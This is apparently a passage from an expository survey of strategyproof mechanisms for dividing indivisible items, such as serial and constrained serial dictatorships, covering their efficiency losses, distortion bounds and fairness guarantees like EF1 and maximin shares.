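Pycia and Ünver (2022), in *Outside options in neutral allocation of discrete resources*, prove a replacement for the theorem. They assume that the mechanism is group-strategyproof and neutral, never gives an agent an item she likes less than nothing, and never leaves an item unassigned if someone prefers it to what she got. The mechanisms that satisfy these conditions are *binary serial dictatorships*, in which the next agent to choose may depend on which earlier agents declined, but not on which items the others took. All of them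 are Pareto efficient. If every agent ranks taking nothing last, no one declines while items remain, and the order is fixed again.

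## Several items each, when the outcome must be efficient

In Svensson's theorem, where each agent gets one item, efficiency follows from the other conditions, but this is no longer true when agents can get several items each. The early theorems for that case therefore require efficiency or a condition that implies it. Which mechanisms satisfy the conditions depends on what preferences the agents may have.

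### When agents may want any bundle

Pápai's *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* (2001) allows every strict ranking of bundles, so an heir may find some items a nuisance, or want two items together but neither alone. Items may also go to nobody. Instead of efficiency, the theorem requires *citizen sovereignty*, which means that every allocation is the outcome at some preference profile. The paper proves that a mechanism is strategyproof, nonbossy and citizen-sovereign if and only if it is a sequential dictatorship, in which who chooses next may depend on what earlier agents took.

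Citizen sovereignty and the other two conditions together imply efficiency, although citizen sovereignty alone looks much weaker. The argument resembles the one for single items, with citizen sovereignty in place of renaming. Suppose a mechanism chose allocation x where allocation y would be better for someone and worse for nobody. If every agent moves her bundle in y to the top of her ranking and her bundle in x to second place, monotonicity keeps the outcome at x. By citizen sovereignty, the mechanism chooses y at some other profile, and the same change of reports there keeps the outcome at y. If the agents order the remaining bundles the same way in both cases, they reach the same profile, where the mechanism can't choose both x and y.

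The converse is easier to prove. For any allocation, there is a profile at which each agent's favourite bundle is the one the allocation gives her, and an efficient mechanism must choose that allocation at that profile. The theorem is therefore equivalent when stated with Pareto efficiency, as later authors often state it, including Kratz (2014) in *Overlapping Multiple Assignments*.

With two agents the proof is short. It starts from the profile at which Ada and Ben both rank getting everything first and getting nothing second. These preferences are strange, but the theorem allows them. An efficient mechanism must give everything to one of them, say Ada. The next question is whether Ben could get anything by changing his report.

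- He can't get everything, because he would then gain by lying.
- Suppose some report got him a smaller bundle S. Now let his true ranking be everything first, S second and nothing third. By efficiency, one of the two must get everything. If Ben does, he could have used this report to gain at the original profile. If Ada does, Ben has nothing, and he would gain by submitting the report that gets him S.

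So Ben always gets nothing when Ada submits this report, and by efficiency Ada gets everything. Suppose instead that her favourite is a smaller bundle T and her second choice is everything. She can secure everything by claiming to want it most, so an honest report must get her either T or everything. If it got her everything, Ben would have nothing, and cutting her bundle to T would make her better off and him no worse off. She therefore gets T. Since this report gets her T whatever Ben reports, she must get T whenever it is her favourite. Ada therefore always gets her favourite bundle, and by efficiency Ben gets his favourite bundle of the remaining items.

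With more agents, Pápai's thesis shows that even a coalition of all the others can't take anything from the first agent. Once her report is fixed, the others divide the items she leaves by a mechanism that meets the same conditions, so one of them must be the dictator over those items. By nonbossiness, who this second dictator is depends only on the first agent's bundle, not on the rest of her ranking. The same reasoning identifies the third agent, and so on.

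### A dictatorship without a fixed order

With three agents, the order of the second and third can depend on what the first takes. Suppose Ada chooses first from the armchair (a), bookcase (b), clock (c) and desk (d). If she takes at most one item, Ben chooses second and Cleo third. If she takes two or more, Cleo chooses second and Ben third. Ben and Cleo each want the clock alone, and would rather have nothing than any other bundle.

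| Ada's favourite bundle | Second to choose | Ada gets | Ben gets | Cleo gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | Ben | {a} | {c} | nothing |
| {b} | Ben | {b} | {c} | nothing |
| {a, b} | Cleo | {a, b} | nothing | {c} |

Like every sequential dictatorship, this mechanism is strategyproof and nonbossy. It is also neutral, since the order depends on how many items Ada takes, not which ones. Neutrality therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed order when agents may leave items they don't want. The same freedom allows the order in Pycia and Ünver's binary serial dictatorships to depend on who declined an item.

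Neutrality would fail, as before, if the order depended on a particular item. If Ben chose second only when Ada took the armchair, Cleo would get the clock in the second row of the table but not in the first, although the rows differ only in that the armchair and the bookcase are swapped.

To obtain a fixed order, Pápai strengthens nonbossiness. Under *strong nonbossiness*, an agent who changes her report must not change the others' bundles, even if her own bundle changes, provided that nobody else held the items she gains and nobody else receives the items she gives up. The mechanism in the table violates this condition. When Ada asks for {a, b} instead of {a}, she gains a bookcase that nobody held, yet the clock moves from Ben to Cleo. Only serial dictatorships are strategyproof, strongly nonbossy and efficient.

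Ehlers and Klaus (2003), in *Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems*, also arrive at a fixed order, but from different assumptions. They require efficiency and that no coalition can gain by lying together, a condition that implies both strategyproofness and nonbossiness. Again, only sequential dictatorships satisfy these requirements, and Kratz notes that this holds for smaller classes of preferences than Pápai's. One such class is *separable* preferences, under which an item that improves one bundle improves every bundle.

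Ehlers and Klaus then add *resource monotonicity*: if the set of available items grows or shrinks, nobody may gain while somebody else loses. In the example, suppose Ada would like both the armchair and the bookcase, but the bookcase is missing. She takes the armchair and Ben takes the clock. If the bookcase is then found, Ada takes both, Cleo chooses before Ben, and Ben gets nothing. Only serial dictatorships avoid every such case.

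With separable preferences, a serial dictatorship is resource-monotonic because Ada takes every item she likes, whatever else is available. A new item never makes her take an old one that she used to leave, so Ben can still choose from everything he could before. This argument fails if preferences may take any form. In a house with only an armchair and a bookcase, Ada might take the armchair and leave Ben the bookcase. If a clock that looks perfect on the bookcase is added, she may take the clock and the bookcase instead, leaving Ben the armchair, which he likes less than the bookcase. Kratz proves that when agents may hold any strict preferences, no efficient mechanism is resource-monotonic.

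Klaus and Miyagawa (2002), in *Strategy-proofness, solidarity, and consistency for multiple assignment problems*, combine strategyproofness and efficiency with other requirements about how an outcome should respond to changes, such as the departure of an agent. They find that "in most of the cases" only serial dictatorships remain. (Kratz's summary of their result omits this qualification.)

### When every item is welcome

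The dictatorships described so far have no quotas. That may be tolerable when each heir wants only two or three pieces, but when preferences are monotone, the first heir takes the whole estate.

With such preferences citizen sovereignty no longer helps, because it would require the mechanism to give everything to Ada at some profile. Suppose Ben changes his report at that profile. If he now gets something, he has gained by lying, since any bundle is better than none. If he still gets nothing, then by nonbossiness nobody else's bundle changes either. The same applies to each of the other agents in turn, so Ada gets everything whatever they report. By strategyproofness, she also gets everything whatever she reports. A strategyproof and nonbossy mechanism must therefore either give everything to the same person at every profile or never give everything to anyone, so the organiser has to limit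 what each agent can take to avoid a dictator.

In the 2000 paper on quotas, Pápai showed that the strategyproof, nonbossy, Pareto efficient and neutral mechanisms for this case are constrained serial dictatorships, even though none of these conditions involves quotas. Which quotas are possible depends on the preferences agents may have.

If preferences need only be monotone, every agent after the first may take at most one item. Hosseini and Larson (2019), in *Multiple Assignment Problems under Lexicographic Preferences*, call mechanisms with this limit "quasi-dictatorial". To see why a second agent can't have two items, suppose Ada takes the armchair and bookcase and Ben gets the clock and desk. Ada may prefer the bookcase, clock and desk to her pair, and Ben may prefer the armchair alone to his. Both would then gain by trading the armchair for the clock and desk.

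A quota of one prevents such trades. Suppose there are six items, and Ada takes four before Ben and Cleo take one each. Ben and Cleo will each reject any trade that leaves them with nothing, so Ada can't end up with more than four items. She already has her favourite bundle of at most four, so she must keep it. Ben already has his favourite of the remaining two items, so he and Cleo can't do better either.

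With quantity-monotonic preferences, under which an agent always prefers a bundle with more items, any quotas that add up to the number of items give an efficient outcome. Nobody will accept fewer items than she has, and all the items are already allocated, so an improvement would have to leave everybody with as many items as before. But the first agent already has her favourite bundle of that size, the second has her favourite from what is left, and so on, so no improvement is possible.

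Neutrality keeps the order and the quotas fixed. If the first agent always takes two items, renaming the items can turn any bundle she might take into any other, so her choice can't affect who picks next or that agent's quota. In the example where Ben and Cleo changed places, the change depended on Ada sometimes taking one item and sometimes two, which can't happen when she always wants as many items as her quota allows.

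Hosseini and Larson's summary of these two theorems omits neutrality, but the theorems are false without it. In an example from Pápai's thesis, three agents share two items. In effect, Ada owns the armchair, Ben owns the bookcase, and they swap if each prefers the other's item. Cleo never gets anything. The mechanism is strategyproof, nonbossy and efficient. With only two items, monotone preferences are automatically quantity-monotonic, so the example fits the preference assumptions of both theorems. But neither Ada nor Ben always chooses first, because Ada gets the armchair when both prefer it and Ben gets the bookcase when both prefer that.

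For three heirs and six items, all 93 constrained serial dictatorships that hand out everything are efficient when preferences are quantity-monotonic. When preferences are merely monotone, only 15 are:

- In 3, one heir takes all six items.
- In 6, one heir takes five and another gets the last.
- In 6, one heir takes four and the others then choose one each.

The same 15 remain if preferences must be additive, because additive values allow the trade of one item for two. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (2017) calls it "somewhat surprising" that, with additive values, the neutral and efficient strategyproof mechanisms are not all dictatorships. With two agents, for example, the first can take all items but one.

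### When the quotas come first

Some problems fix the number of items each agent must receive, as when a department needs every lecturer to teach exactly three courses. Hatfield (2009), in *Strategy-proof, efficient, and nonbossy quota allocations*, assumes that each agent has a quota that must be filled exactly and that preferences are responsive. The only strategyproof, efficient and nonbossy mechanisms are then sequential dictatorships, in which each agent takes her favourite bundle of the required size. If the mechanism must also be neutral, only serial dictatorships remain.

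Any quotas are compatible with efficiency here, because an allocation counts as an improvement only if it fills the same quotas. Ada can't trade one of her items for two of Ben's, even if both would prefer it, because both would then miss their quotas. An organiser who could relax the quotas might therefore still find a trade that benefits everyone.

Hatfield requires only that quotas be filled exactly, but Hosseini and Larson describe them as "precisely fixed and equal". Equal quotas don't by themselves preserve efficiency with general preferences, though Hosseini and Larson suggest that they are one of only two ways to do so. In the trade of the armchair for the clock and desk, Ada and Ben both had a quota of two. Hatfield's model prevents such trades by fixing the sizes of the bundles.

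Hosseini and Larson let the sizes change but assume lexicographic preferences. They also let the organiser hand out only some of the items, so they weaken efficiency to match. They call an allocation of C items *Pareto C-efficient* if no other allocation of C items is better for someone and worse for nobody.

With lexicographic preferences, constrained serial dictatorships satisfy this condition for any quotas. Suppose Ada has taken her two favourite items. Any other bundle at least as good for her must contain both, since no number of lesser items makes up for losing one. So she keeps her items in any improvement, and Ben, choosing from the rest, keeps his for the same reason. An improvement could only add unassigned items, which would increase the number handed out. Hosseini and Larson prove that, for lexicographic preferences, a mechanism is strategyproof, nonbossy, neutral and Pareto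 C-efficient if and only if it is a constrained serial dictatorship.

The proof follows Svensson's, except that each agent contributes as many items to the common ranking as her quota allows. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have quotas of 1, 2 and 1. Ada ranks the items a, b, c, d; Ben ranks them c, a, b, d; and Cleo ranks them a, c, d, b. Ada takes a, Ben takes c and b, and Cleo is left with d, so the common ranking is a, c, b, d. If all three reported this ranking, they would receive the same bundles as before.

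When agents receive several items each, the proof must also show that at a unanimous profile the mechanism gives each agent a consecutive block of the common ranking. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben both report a, b, c, and that Ada gets {a, c} and Ben gets {b}. By neutrality, Ada then gets the first and third items at every unanimous profile. Now let Ben's true ranking be b, c, a, while Ada's is still a, b, c.

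- If Ada is honest, she gets {a, c}. Compared with the profile where both report a, b, c, only Ben's report has changed, and nothing is now above his own item b, so by monotonicity the allocation stays the same.
- If Ada reports b, a, c, she gets {a, b}. At the profile where both report b, c, a, she gets the first and third items, b and a, and she then only moves a up past c.

Ada prefers {a, b}, so she gains by lying. The combination of items at the unanimous profile was the one the picking sequence ABA produces, and her lie is the one that makes interleaved sequences manipulable.

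Hosseini and Larson treat the quotas as part of the mechanism from the start. Babaioff and Manaker Morag's 2024 theorem, which also covers lexicographic preferences, does not require efficiency.

### How the theorems compare

All the theorems in the table assume strategyproofness and nonbossiness, or conditions that imply them.

| Theorem | Preferences | Further conditions | Mechanisms left |
|---|---|---|---|
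| Pápai, 2001 | any strict ranking of bundles | citizen sovereignty | sequential dictatorships |
| Pápai, 2001 | any strict ranking of bundles | efficiency, strong nonbossiness | serial dictatorships |
| Pápai, 2000 | monotone | efficiency, neutrality | constrained serial dictatorships in which only the first agent may take more than one item |
| Pápai, 2000 | quantity-monotonic | efficiency, neutrality | constrained serial dictatorships |
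| Ehlers and Klaus | separable, among others | efficiency, no gain from joint lies | sequential dictatorships |
| Ehlers and Klaus | separable, among others | the same, with resource monotonicity | serial dictatorships |
| Hatfield | responsive, with quotas that must be filled exactly | efficiency | sequential dictatorships within the quotas |
| Hatfield | responsive, with quotas that must be filled exactly | efficiency, neutrality | serial dictatorships within the quotas |
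| Hosseini and Larson | lexicographic | C-efficiency, neutrality | constrained serial dictatorships |

Allowing more kinds of preferences rules out mechanisms in two ways. Agents have more reports to choose from and more reasons to lie, so fewer mechanisms are strategyproof. There are also more profiles at which a trade would benefit everyone, so fewer mechanisms are efficient. Quotas are an example of the second effect. Any quotas are efficient if agents always prefer bigger bundles, because nobody will give up two items for one. Any quotas are also efficient if preferences are lexicographic, because nobody will give up a favourite for any number of lesser items. Additive preferences allow agents of both kinds, who can trade with each other, so some quotas are inefficient.

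If items may be unwanted, even the quasi-dictatorial mechanisms are inefficient, and only dictatorships without quotas are left. For example, Ada may want all six items when her quota is four, while Ben and Cleo want none.

A proof that only certain mechanisms meet the conditions is therefore more informative when it covers a small class of preferences. Hatfield points out that the negative results for responsive preferences carry over to more general ones. Extending a result in this way usually needs an argument, because how a mechanism treats lexicographic reports doesn't immediately determine how it treats others. Monte and Tumennasan (2015), in *Centralized Allocation in Multiple Markets*, give one for problems in which each agent gets one item from each of several categories. They prove that only sequential dictatorships are strategyproof, nonbossy and efficient if preferences are lexicographic,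 and then extend this to every larger class by replacing the lexicographic reports with others.

The class can also be too small for the theorem to hold. Suppose each professor in a department teaches one undergraduate course and one graduate course. The professors choose undergraduate courses in one order and graduate courses in the reverse order, which seems fairer than letting the same person go first twice. Monte and Tumennasan observe that such a mechanism is strategyproof and nonbossy, because a choice in one category doesn't affect what is available in the other, but that it can be inefficient. In one of their examples, the first professor cares most about a graduate course that the second holds, and the second cares most about an undergraduate course that the first holds. Both would gain by exchanging their whole bundles.

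If every professor ranks all undergraduate courses above all graduate ones, this can't happen. No professor will accept a worse undergraduate course to get a better graduate one, so professors can only trade within a category, and the picking order leaves no mutually beneficial trades there. The mechanism is then strategyproof, nonbossy and efficient without being a sequential dictatorship.

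## What the mechanisms lose in efficiency

Suppose Ada and Ben divide an armchair (a), a bookcase (b) and a clock (c). Ada picks first with a quota of one, and Ben gets the other two items. In an example from Babaioff and Manaker Morag, Ada values the items at 11, 10 and 10, and Ben values them at 10, 1 and 1.

| | Ada's bundle | Worth to Ada | Ben's bundle | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the mechanism | {a} | 11 | {b, c} | 2 |
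| After exchanging bundles | {b, c} | 20 | {a} | 10 |

Both would gain from the exchange, but the mechanism can't make it because the organiser set the quotas before learning that Ada would rather have two other items than her favourite.

If Ada and Ben can trade afterwards to remove the inefficiency, honest picking may no longer be best. Suppose Ada values the armchair at 10, the bookcase at 11 and the clock at 10, while Ben's values are as before. If she takes the bookcase, Ben gets the armchair and the clock and won't give up the armchair, so she ends with 11. If she takes the armchair instead, Ben will trade her both other items for it, and she ends with 21.

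Whenever an agent after the first may take two or more items, some preference profile allows a trade like this one, because the first agent may care mostly about the number of items and the later agent mostly about an item the first has taken. So among the mechanisms in Pápai's quota theorem for monotone preferences, only those that hand out every item and give each agent after the first at most one are efficient.

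With n agents and m items, efficiency requires the first agent to take at least m − n + 1 items. If five agents share seventeen items, she gets at least thirteen. The agent who already has the advantage of choosing first therefore gets the largest bundle, which Babaioff and Manaker Morag consider very unfair even when all the items are identical. The problem disappears only when there are no more items than agents, because everyone can then have a quota of one or zero.

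### Three standards of efficiency

Whether an outcome is efficient depends on which changes count as improvements. *Full Pareto efficiency* counts any reallocation that benefits someone and hurts nobody. A weaker standard counts only reallocations that keep each agent's number of items the same. A third standard, efficiency under pairwise dominance, counts only those that the organiser can recognise as improvements from the agents' rankings of single items. With additive preferences, mechanisms that hand out every item compare as follows:

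| Mechanism | Full Pareto efficiency | Efficiency among equal bundle sizes | Efficiency under pairwise dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained serial dictatorship, at most one item for everyone after the first | always | always | always |
| Any other constrained serial dictatorship | not always | always | always |
| The picking sequence ABBA | not always | not always | always |

The exchange of Ada's armchair for Ben's two items rules out only full Pareto efficiency. It changes the sizes of their bundles, and we can't tell from the rankings that Ada gains, since she ranks each of the bookcase and the clock below the armchair.

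As with Hatfield's fixed quotas, no constrained serial dictatorship allows an improvement that keeps every bundle the same size. If the mechanism also hands out every item, it is efficient under pairwise dominance. A bundle can't dominate a larger one, so an improvement that can be inferred from the rankings can't shrink anyone's bundle. Since no items are left over, it can't enlarge one bundle without shrinking another. Any such improvement would therefore have to keep every bundle the same size, which the mechanism rules out.

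ABBA, by contrast, isn't efficient even among allocations with the same bundle sizes, as the earlier swap of {a, d} for {b, c} showed. In a more lopsided example from Chernulich and Yenmez, Ada values a, b, c and d at 4, 3, 2 and 0.5, and Ben values them at 100, 3, 2 and 1. Ada picks first and last and gets {a, d}, worth 4.5 to her, while Ben gets {b, c}, worth 5 to him. If they exchanged bundles, Ada would have 5 and Ben would have 101.

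This improvement can't be detected from the rankings, and every picking sequence is efficient under pairwise dominance. Suppose another allocation gave each agent a bundle that dominates her current one. The agent who picked first must keep her first pick, since she likes no other item as much. At each later turn, any item the picker prefers to her pick already belongs to someone who must keep it, so the picker must keep her own pick too. The two allocations are therefore the same.

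In the same example, the constrained serial dictatorship AABB gives Ada {a, b}, worth 7 to her, and Ben {c, d}, worth 3 to him. This outcome is fully Pareto efficient, because Ada values every bundle that lacks a or b at less than 7. But the two values total 10, whereas giving Ben all four items would produce 106. If Ben had picked first, the total would have been 105.5. Pareto efficiency ensures only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, and here a small loss for Ada would bring Ben a much larger gain.

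### The worst case when each agent gets one item

Theorists measure losses of this kind by dividing the highest possible total of the agents' values by the total that the mechanism achieves. The largest such ratio over all profiles is the mechanism's *distortion*. A mechanism with a distortion of 5 may achieve as little as a fifth of the highest possible total.

The agents' values must be on a common scale for the sum to mean anything. As Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Few Queries Go a Long Way*, if two agents want the same item most and the organiser knows only their rankings, the one who misses out might value it a million times more than the other, so the possible loss has no limit. Most authors therefore use *unit-sum* values, where each agent's values for the items add up to 1. Some use *unit-range* values, where each agent values her best item at 1 and her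 worst at 0.

Suppose ten agents, each with values summing to 1, take one item each from a set of ten in a serial dictatorship. Agent 1 values every item at about 0.1 but slightly prefers item 1. Agent 2 places almost all its value on item 1, agent 3 on item 2, and so on up to agent 10, who places it on item 9. Among the other items, these nine agents prefer lower numbers. Agent 1 takes item 1, so agent 2 takes item 2, which agent 3 wanted, and each later agent also finds its favourite taken. The total value is about 0.1. If agent 1 had taken item 10, everyone else could have had their favourite, for a total of about 9.1, or 91 times as much.

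With n agents, the factor in this example is close to n². It cannot exceed n², because the first agent gets her favourite item, which is worth at least 1/n to her, and no allocation is worth more than n in total. With unit-range values, the first agent's favourite is worth 1, so the factor is at most n.

The example is adapted from *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2015), which proves that every deterministic mechanism for this problem has a loss of order n² with unit-sum values, and at least of order n with unit-range values, even if agents report numerical values instead of rankings. But the paper measures the loss at each mechanism's worst Nash equilibrium, which may be worse than the outcome when everyone is honest.

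Truthful reporting doesn't prevent this loss under strategyproof and nonbossy mechanisms. Suppose everyone first ranks the items 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agents are numbered so that agent k gets item k. Then suppose the agents' values change to those in the example. Agent 3 now ranks item 2 above item 1, but no item she ranked below item 3 has moved above it. The same is true of every other agent and her own item. By monotonicity, the allocation stays the same, and its total value is again only about 1/n.

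This loss comes mainly from using only rankings, which don't show how much each agent values an item, and not from strategyproofness. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that every deterministic rule that uses only rankings loses a factor of order n² with unit-sum values, whether or not it is strategyproof.

### The worst case when agents get several items

Rankings also limit what a mechanism can achieve when agents receive several items. In *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information*, Halpern and Shah (2021) assume additive unit-sum values and prove that no rule based on rankings alone, even a randomized one, can guarantee a loss smaller than a factor of n.

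In a version of their argument with three heirs, everyone ranks 1,000 items in the same order. The first heir values only the top 10 items, the second only the top 100, and the third all 1,000. Each spreads a total value of 1 evenly over the items she values. The division with the highest total value gives items 1 to 10 to the first heir, the next 90 to the second, and the last 900 to the third. These bundles are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.9 to them, for a total of 2.8.

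A rule that uses only the rankings, which are identical, hands out the same bundles whichever heir has which pattern of values. There are six ways to assign the three patterns to the heirs. To an heir with any given pattern, the three bundles together are worth at most 1, so she gets at most a third on average over the six cases. The average total is therefore at most 1, and in at least one case the rule loses a factor of 2.8 or more. Longer lists bring the factor as close to 3 as we like.

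With additive values, a constrained serial dictatorship uses only rankings, so it loses at least a factor of n in the worst case, whatever its quotas. The plain serial dictatorship, which gives everything to one agent, loses no more than that, because her bundle is worth 1 and no allocation is worth more than n. It is therefore as good as any constrained one by this measure.

More equal quotas can do worse. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo share six items. Ada values all six almost equally but likes a and b slightly more than the rest, Ben cares almost only about a, and Cleo almost only about b. The best division gives Ben a, Cleo b and Ada the other four items, for a total of about 2.67. Ada picks first:

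| Quotas of Ada, Ben and Cleo | Total value | Factor lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | about 0.33 | 8 |
| 4, 1, 1 | about 0.67 | 4 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

Ada takes a and b under all three lists of quotas, so Ben and Cleo get almost nothing of value. The total depends only on how many items Ada takes. With equal quotas and many items, the loss in examples like this one comes close to a factor of n². Halpern and Shah show that the loss is also of order n² for every deterministic rule that uses only rankings and guarantees envy-freeness up to one item. This guarantee means that any envy disappears when some single item is removed from the envied bundle.

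### When costs are distances

Strategyproofness itself causes a large loss of efficiency if the agents' preferences come from distances. Suppose each agent must travel to one item, as families travel to schools, and wants a short trip. The organiser wants the total distance to be small, but knows how each agent ranks the items by distance and not the distances themselves. Distances are already on a common scale, so they need no normalisation.

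*Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (Charikar, Haqi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with four people who live at positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 along a straight road. The four items are at 2, 4, 8 and just to the left of 0. If the person at 1 takes the item near 0 and everyone else takes the item at their own position, the total distance is just over 1.

If the people choose in order from left to right, the person at 1 takes the item at 2, which is slightly closer to her than the one near 0. The person at 2 then goes to 4, and the person at 4 goes to 8. The person at 8 is left with the item near 0. The total distance is about 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. Each further person doubles the longest trip, so with n people the total is about 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 for ten. Choosing from right to left would have produced the best allocation, but the organiser doesn't know who lives where.

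Earlier researchers had shown that 2ⁿ − 1 is the exact worst case for serial dictatorships. Charikar and colleagues prove that every deterministic mechanism that is strategyproof and Pareto efficient is at least as bad. They show that on the same road, for some arrangement of the agents among the houses, such a mechanism must give the agent at the far right the house at the far left. The theorem does not assume nonbossiness or neutrality, so bossy mechanisms and those in which agents trade do no better.

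The lack of numerical information can't explain the loss in this setting. The same paper reports a deterministic mechanism that also uses only rankings but isn't strategyproof, and its loss grows only as n^0.79, ignoring logarithmic factors. Pareto efficiency doesn't increase the loss by itself either, since any Pareto improvement shortens the total distance, but it matters because the theorem requires it. The proven lower bound for strategyproof mechanisms that may be inefficient grows more slowly than any power of n, so such a mechanism could conceivably have a much smaller worst-case loss.

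### Losses on random values

All these ratios come from profiles designed to make the mechanisms fail. Halpern, Psomas and Zhang (2026), in *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, study strategyproof mechanisms when each agent's value for each item is drawn independently from the same distribution. They compare the expected total value with the expected best total, and find much smaller losses.

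For two agents, the hardest distribution makes an item worth 1 with probability of about 59 percent, an enormous amount (a jackpot) with a tiny probability, and almost nothing otherwise. An item's average value is 1, of which jackpots contribute about 0.41. If Ada picks first and takes only her jackpots, she gets about 0.41 per item in the estate, and Ben gets about 1 per item from the rest. If she takes everything she values, she gets 1, and Ben gets about 0.41 from what is left. The total is 1.41 per item either way, compared with 1.66 in the best allocation, because Ada either leaves Ben items that only she values or takes items that are jackpots for him.

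The ratio of 1.41 to 1.66 is about 0.854. Halpern and colleagues prove that no strategyproof mechanism for two agents can do better on this distribution, and they construct one that achieves at least 0.854 of the best total for every distribution when there are many items. For any number of agents, they find a strategyproof mechanism that achieves about 0.745.

That number comes from a problem about gambling. With many items, a quota works like a threshold, since an agent whose quota is a tenth of the items takes the tenth she values most. Any item she leaves is offered to the next agent, who has her own threshold. A gambler who sees n random prizes one at a time, and must accept or reject each before seeing the next, faces the same choice of thresholds. Halpern and colleagues prove that the best guarantees in the two problems are equal.

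The result depends on the agents' values being independent. Heirs often agree about which pieces are best and differ mainly in how much they care, as in the example with 1,000 items, so the guarantee of 0.745 doesn't apply in such cases.

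## What the mechanisms lose in fairness

An efficient division can still leave some agents badly off, as in the plain serial dictatorship, where the first agent takes everything. The others might object that they prefer her bundle to their own, which economists call *envy*, or that they got less than their fair share. The simplest measure of an agent's fair share is 1/n of the value she places on all the items together, where n is the number of agents. A division is *envy-free* if no agent envies another, and *proportional* if every agent gets at least that share.

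Indivisible items often make both impossible. When two heirs want the same armchair and care about little else, one of them must go without. Strategyproofness also prevents an organiser from always coming as close to the ideal as the items allow. Suppose Ada and Ben share an armchair and nine books. Both value each book at 1, but Ada values the armchair at 10 and Ben values it at a million. If Ben took the armchair and Ada the books, she would have 9 out of 19, almost half. But if Ada picks first, she takes the armchair, and Ben's bundle is worth at most nine millionths of the estate to him. If Ben picks first, the same problem arises when Ada is the one who values the armchair at a million and Ben values it at 10. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* proves that every strategyproof mechanism that hands out everything to two agents with additive values faces profiles like this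 one, and that it can fall arbitrarily far short of the best available division.

### Two weaker standards

Theorists therefore use standards that allow for the loss of one valuable item. To illustrate, suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all value items a to f at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

A division is *envy-free up to one item*, or **EF1**, if any envy disappears when some single item is removed from the envied bundle. In a round robin, Ada gets {a, d}, worth 9, Ben gets {b, e}, worth 7, and Cleo gets {c, f}, worth 5. Cleo envies both Ada and Ben. Removing the armchair would leave Ada only the desk, worth 3, and removing the bookcase would leave Ben only the easel, worth 2, so the division is EF1. In a constrained serial dictatorship with quotas of two each, Ada gets {a, b} and Cleo gets {e, f}, worth 3. Even without the armchair, Ada's bundle is worth 5 to Cleo, so this division is not EF1.

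An agent's **maximin share** is the most value she could guarantee herself by dividing the items into n bundles and receiving the worst one. Cleo would choose {a, f}, {b, e} and {c, d}, which are worth 7 each, so her maximin share is 7. The round robin gives her only 5, so an EF1 division can give an agent less than her maximin share.

The maximin share is at most an nth of the total and can be far less. Ben's best division of the armchair and the nine books into two bundles puts the armchair in one and all the books in the other, so his maximin share is 9. He gets that much when Ada takes the armchair. The division is also EF1, because Ada's bundle is empty without the armchair.

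### How much of the maximin share a mechanism can guarantee

Babaioff and Manaker Morag apply their characterization theorem to agents with strict additive values. They conclude that with n agents and m items, where m is at least n + 2, no strategyproof, nonbossy and neutral mechanism can guarantee every agent more than

1/⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋

of her maximin share. The brackets mean rounding down. Since the theorem leaves only constrained serial dictatorships, it remains to find the best quotas, a problem that Georgios Amanatidis, Georgios Birmpas and Evangelos Markakis had solved in 2016.

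To guarantee every agent some fixed fraction of her maximin share, each agent before the last must take exactly one item. Every agent needs a quota of at least one, because otherwise she gets nothing. Suppose the agents before the last take n or more items between them, and the last agent values n items at 1 each and the rest at almost nothing. Her maximin share is about 1, since she could put one of the n items in each bundle, but the others might take all n and leave her with almost nothing. The n − 1 agents before her can therefore take at most n − 1 items in total, which is one each.

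The second-to-last agent then sets the limit. Suppose she values n − 2 items very highly and the other m − n + 2 at 1 each. If she divided the items into n bundles, she would put each highly valued item in its own bundle and split the rest between the two remaining bundles, so her maximin share is ⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋. But n − 2 agents pick before her, and if they take the items she values highly, she gets a single item worth 1.

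No agent can do worse than this if the last agent gets everything that remains. When an earlier agent picks, at most n − 2 items are gone, so her pick is worth at least x, the value of her (n − 1)th favourite item. However she divides the items into n bundles, at least two bundles contain none of her n − 2 favourites. These two have at most m − n + 2 items between them, none worth more than x, so the one with fewer items is worth at most ⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋ times x, and her maximin share can't exceed that. The last agent loses only n − 1 items to the others, so however she divides the items into n bundles, at least one bundle loses nothing. She therefore always gets her full maximin share.

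| Agents | Items | Best guarantee | Quotas that attain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1/2 | 1, 1, 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/5 | 1, 9 |
| 5 | 20 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 16 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1/498 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 996 |

These guarantees are very weak. If each of the five agents took one of the twenty items and the organiser threw the other fifteen away, everyone would still get at least 1/16 of her maximin share. The best mechanism guarantees only twice that. The best quotas are also unfair even when the twenty items are identical. Every agent's maximin share is then four items, but four of the agents get one item each and the fifth gets sixteen.

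The maximin guarantee also conflicts with full Pareto efficiency, which requires every agent after the first to take at most one item. The agents before the last then take at least m − 1 items. With n + 2 or more items, these can include all n items that the last agent might care about, so no fully efficient constrained serial dictatorship guarantees every agent any positive fraction of her maximin share.

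The organiser can't improve on the bound by asking for numerical values instead of rankings. Babaioff and Manaker Morag show that in a strategyproof and nonbossy mechanism, the allocation can depend only on how each agent ranks the bundles, not on how strongly they feel about them.

### Why limiting envy means discarding items

EF1 is harder to satisfy. Babaioff and Manaker Morag show that a strategyproof, nonbossy and neutral mechanism that always satisfies it can allocate at most n + 1 items when values are additive and strict. Again, only the quotas matter:

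1. Nobody before the last agent may take two items. If Ada takes two, the last agent might value those two and almost nothing else. After the removal of either one, she would still envy Ada for the other.
2. The last agent may take at most two. Suppose she takes three and everybody values all the items almost equally. An agent with one item would envy her even after the removal of one of the three.
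3. If some agent has a quota of zero, the last agent may take at most one, for the same reason.

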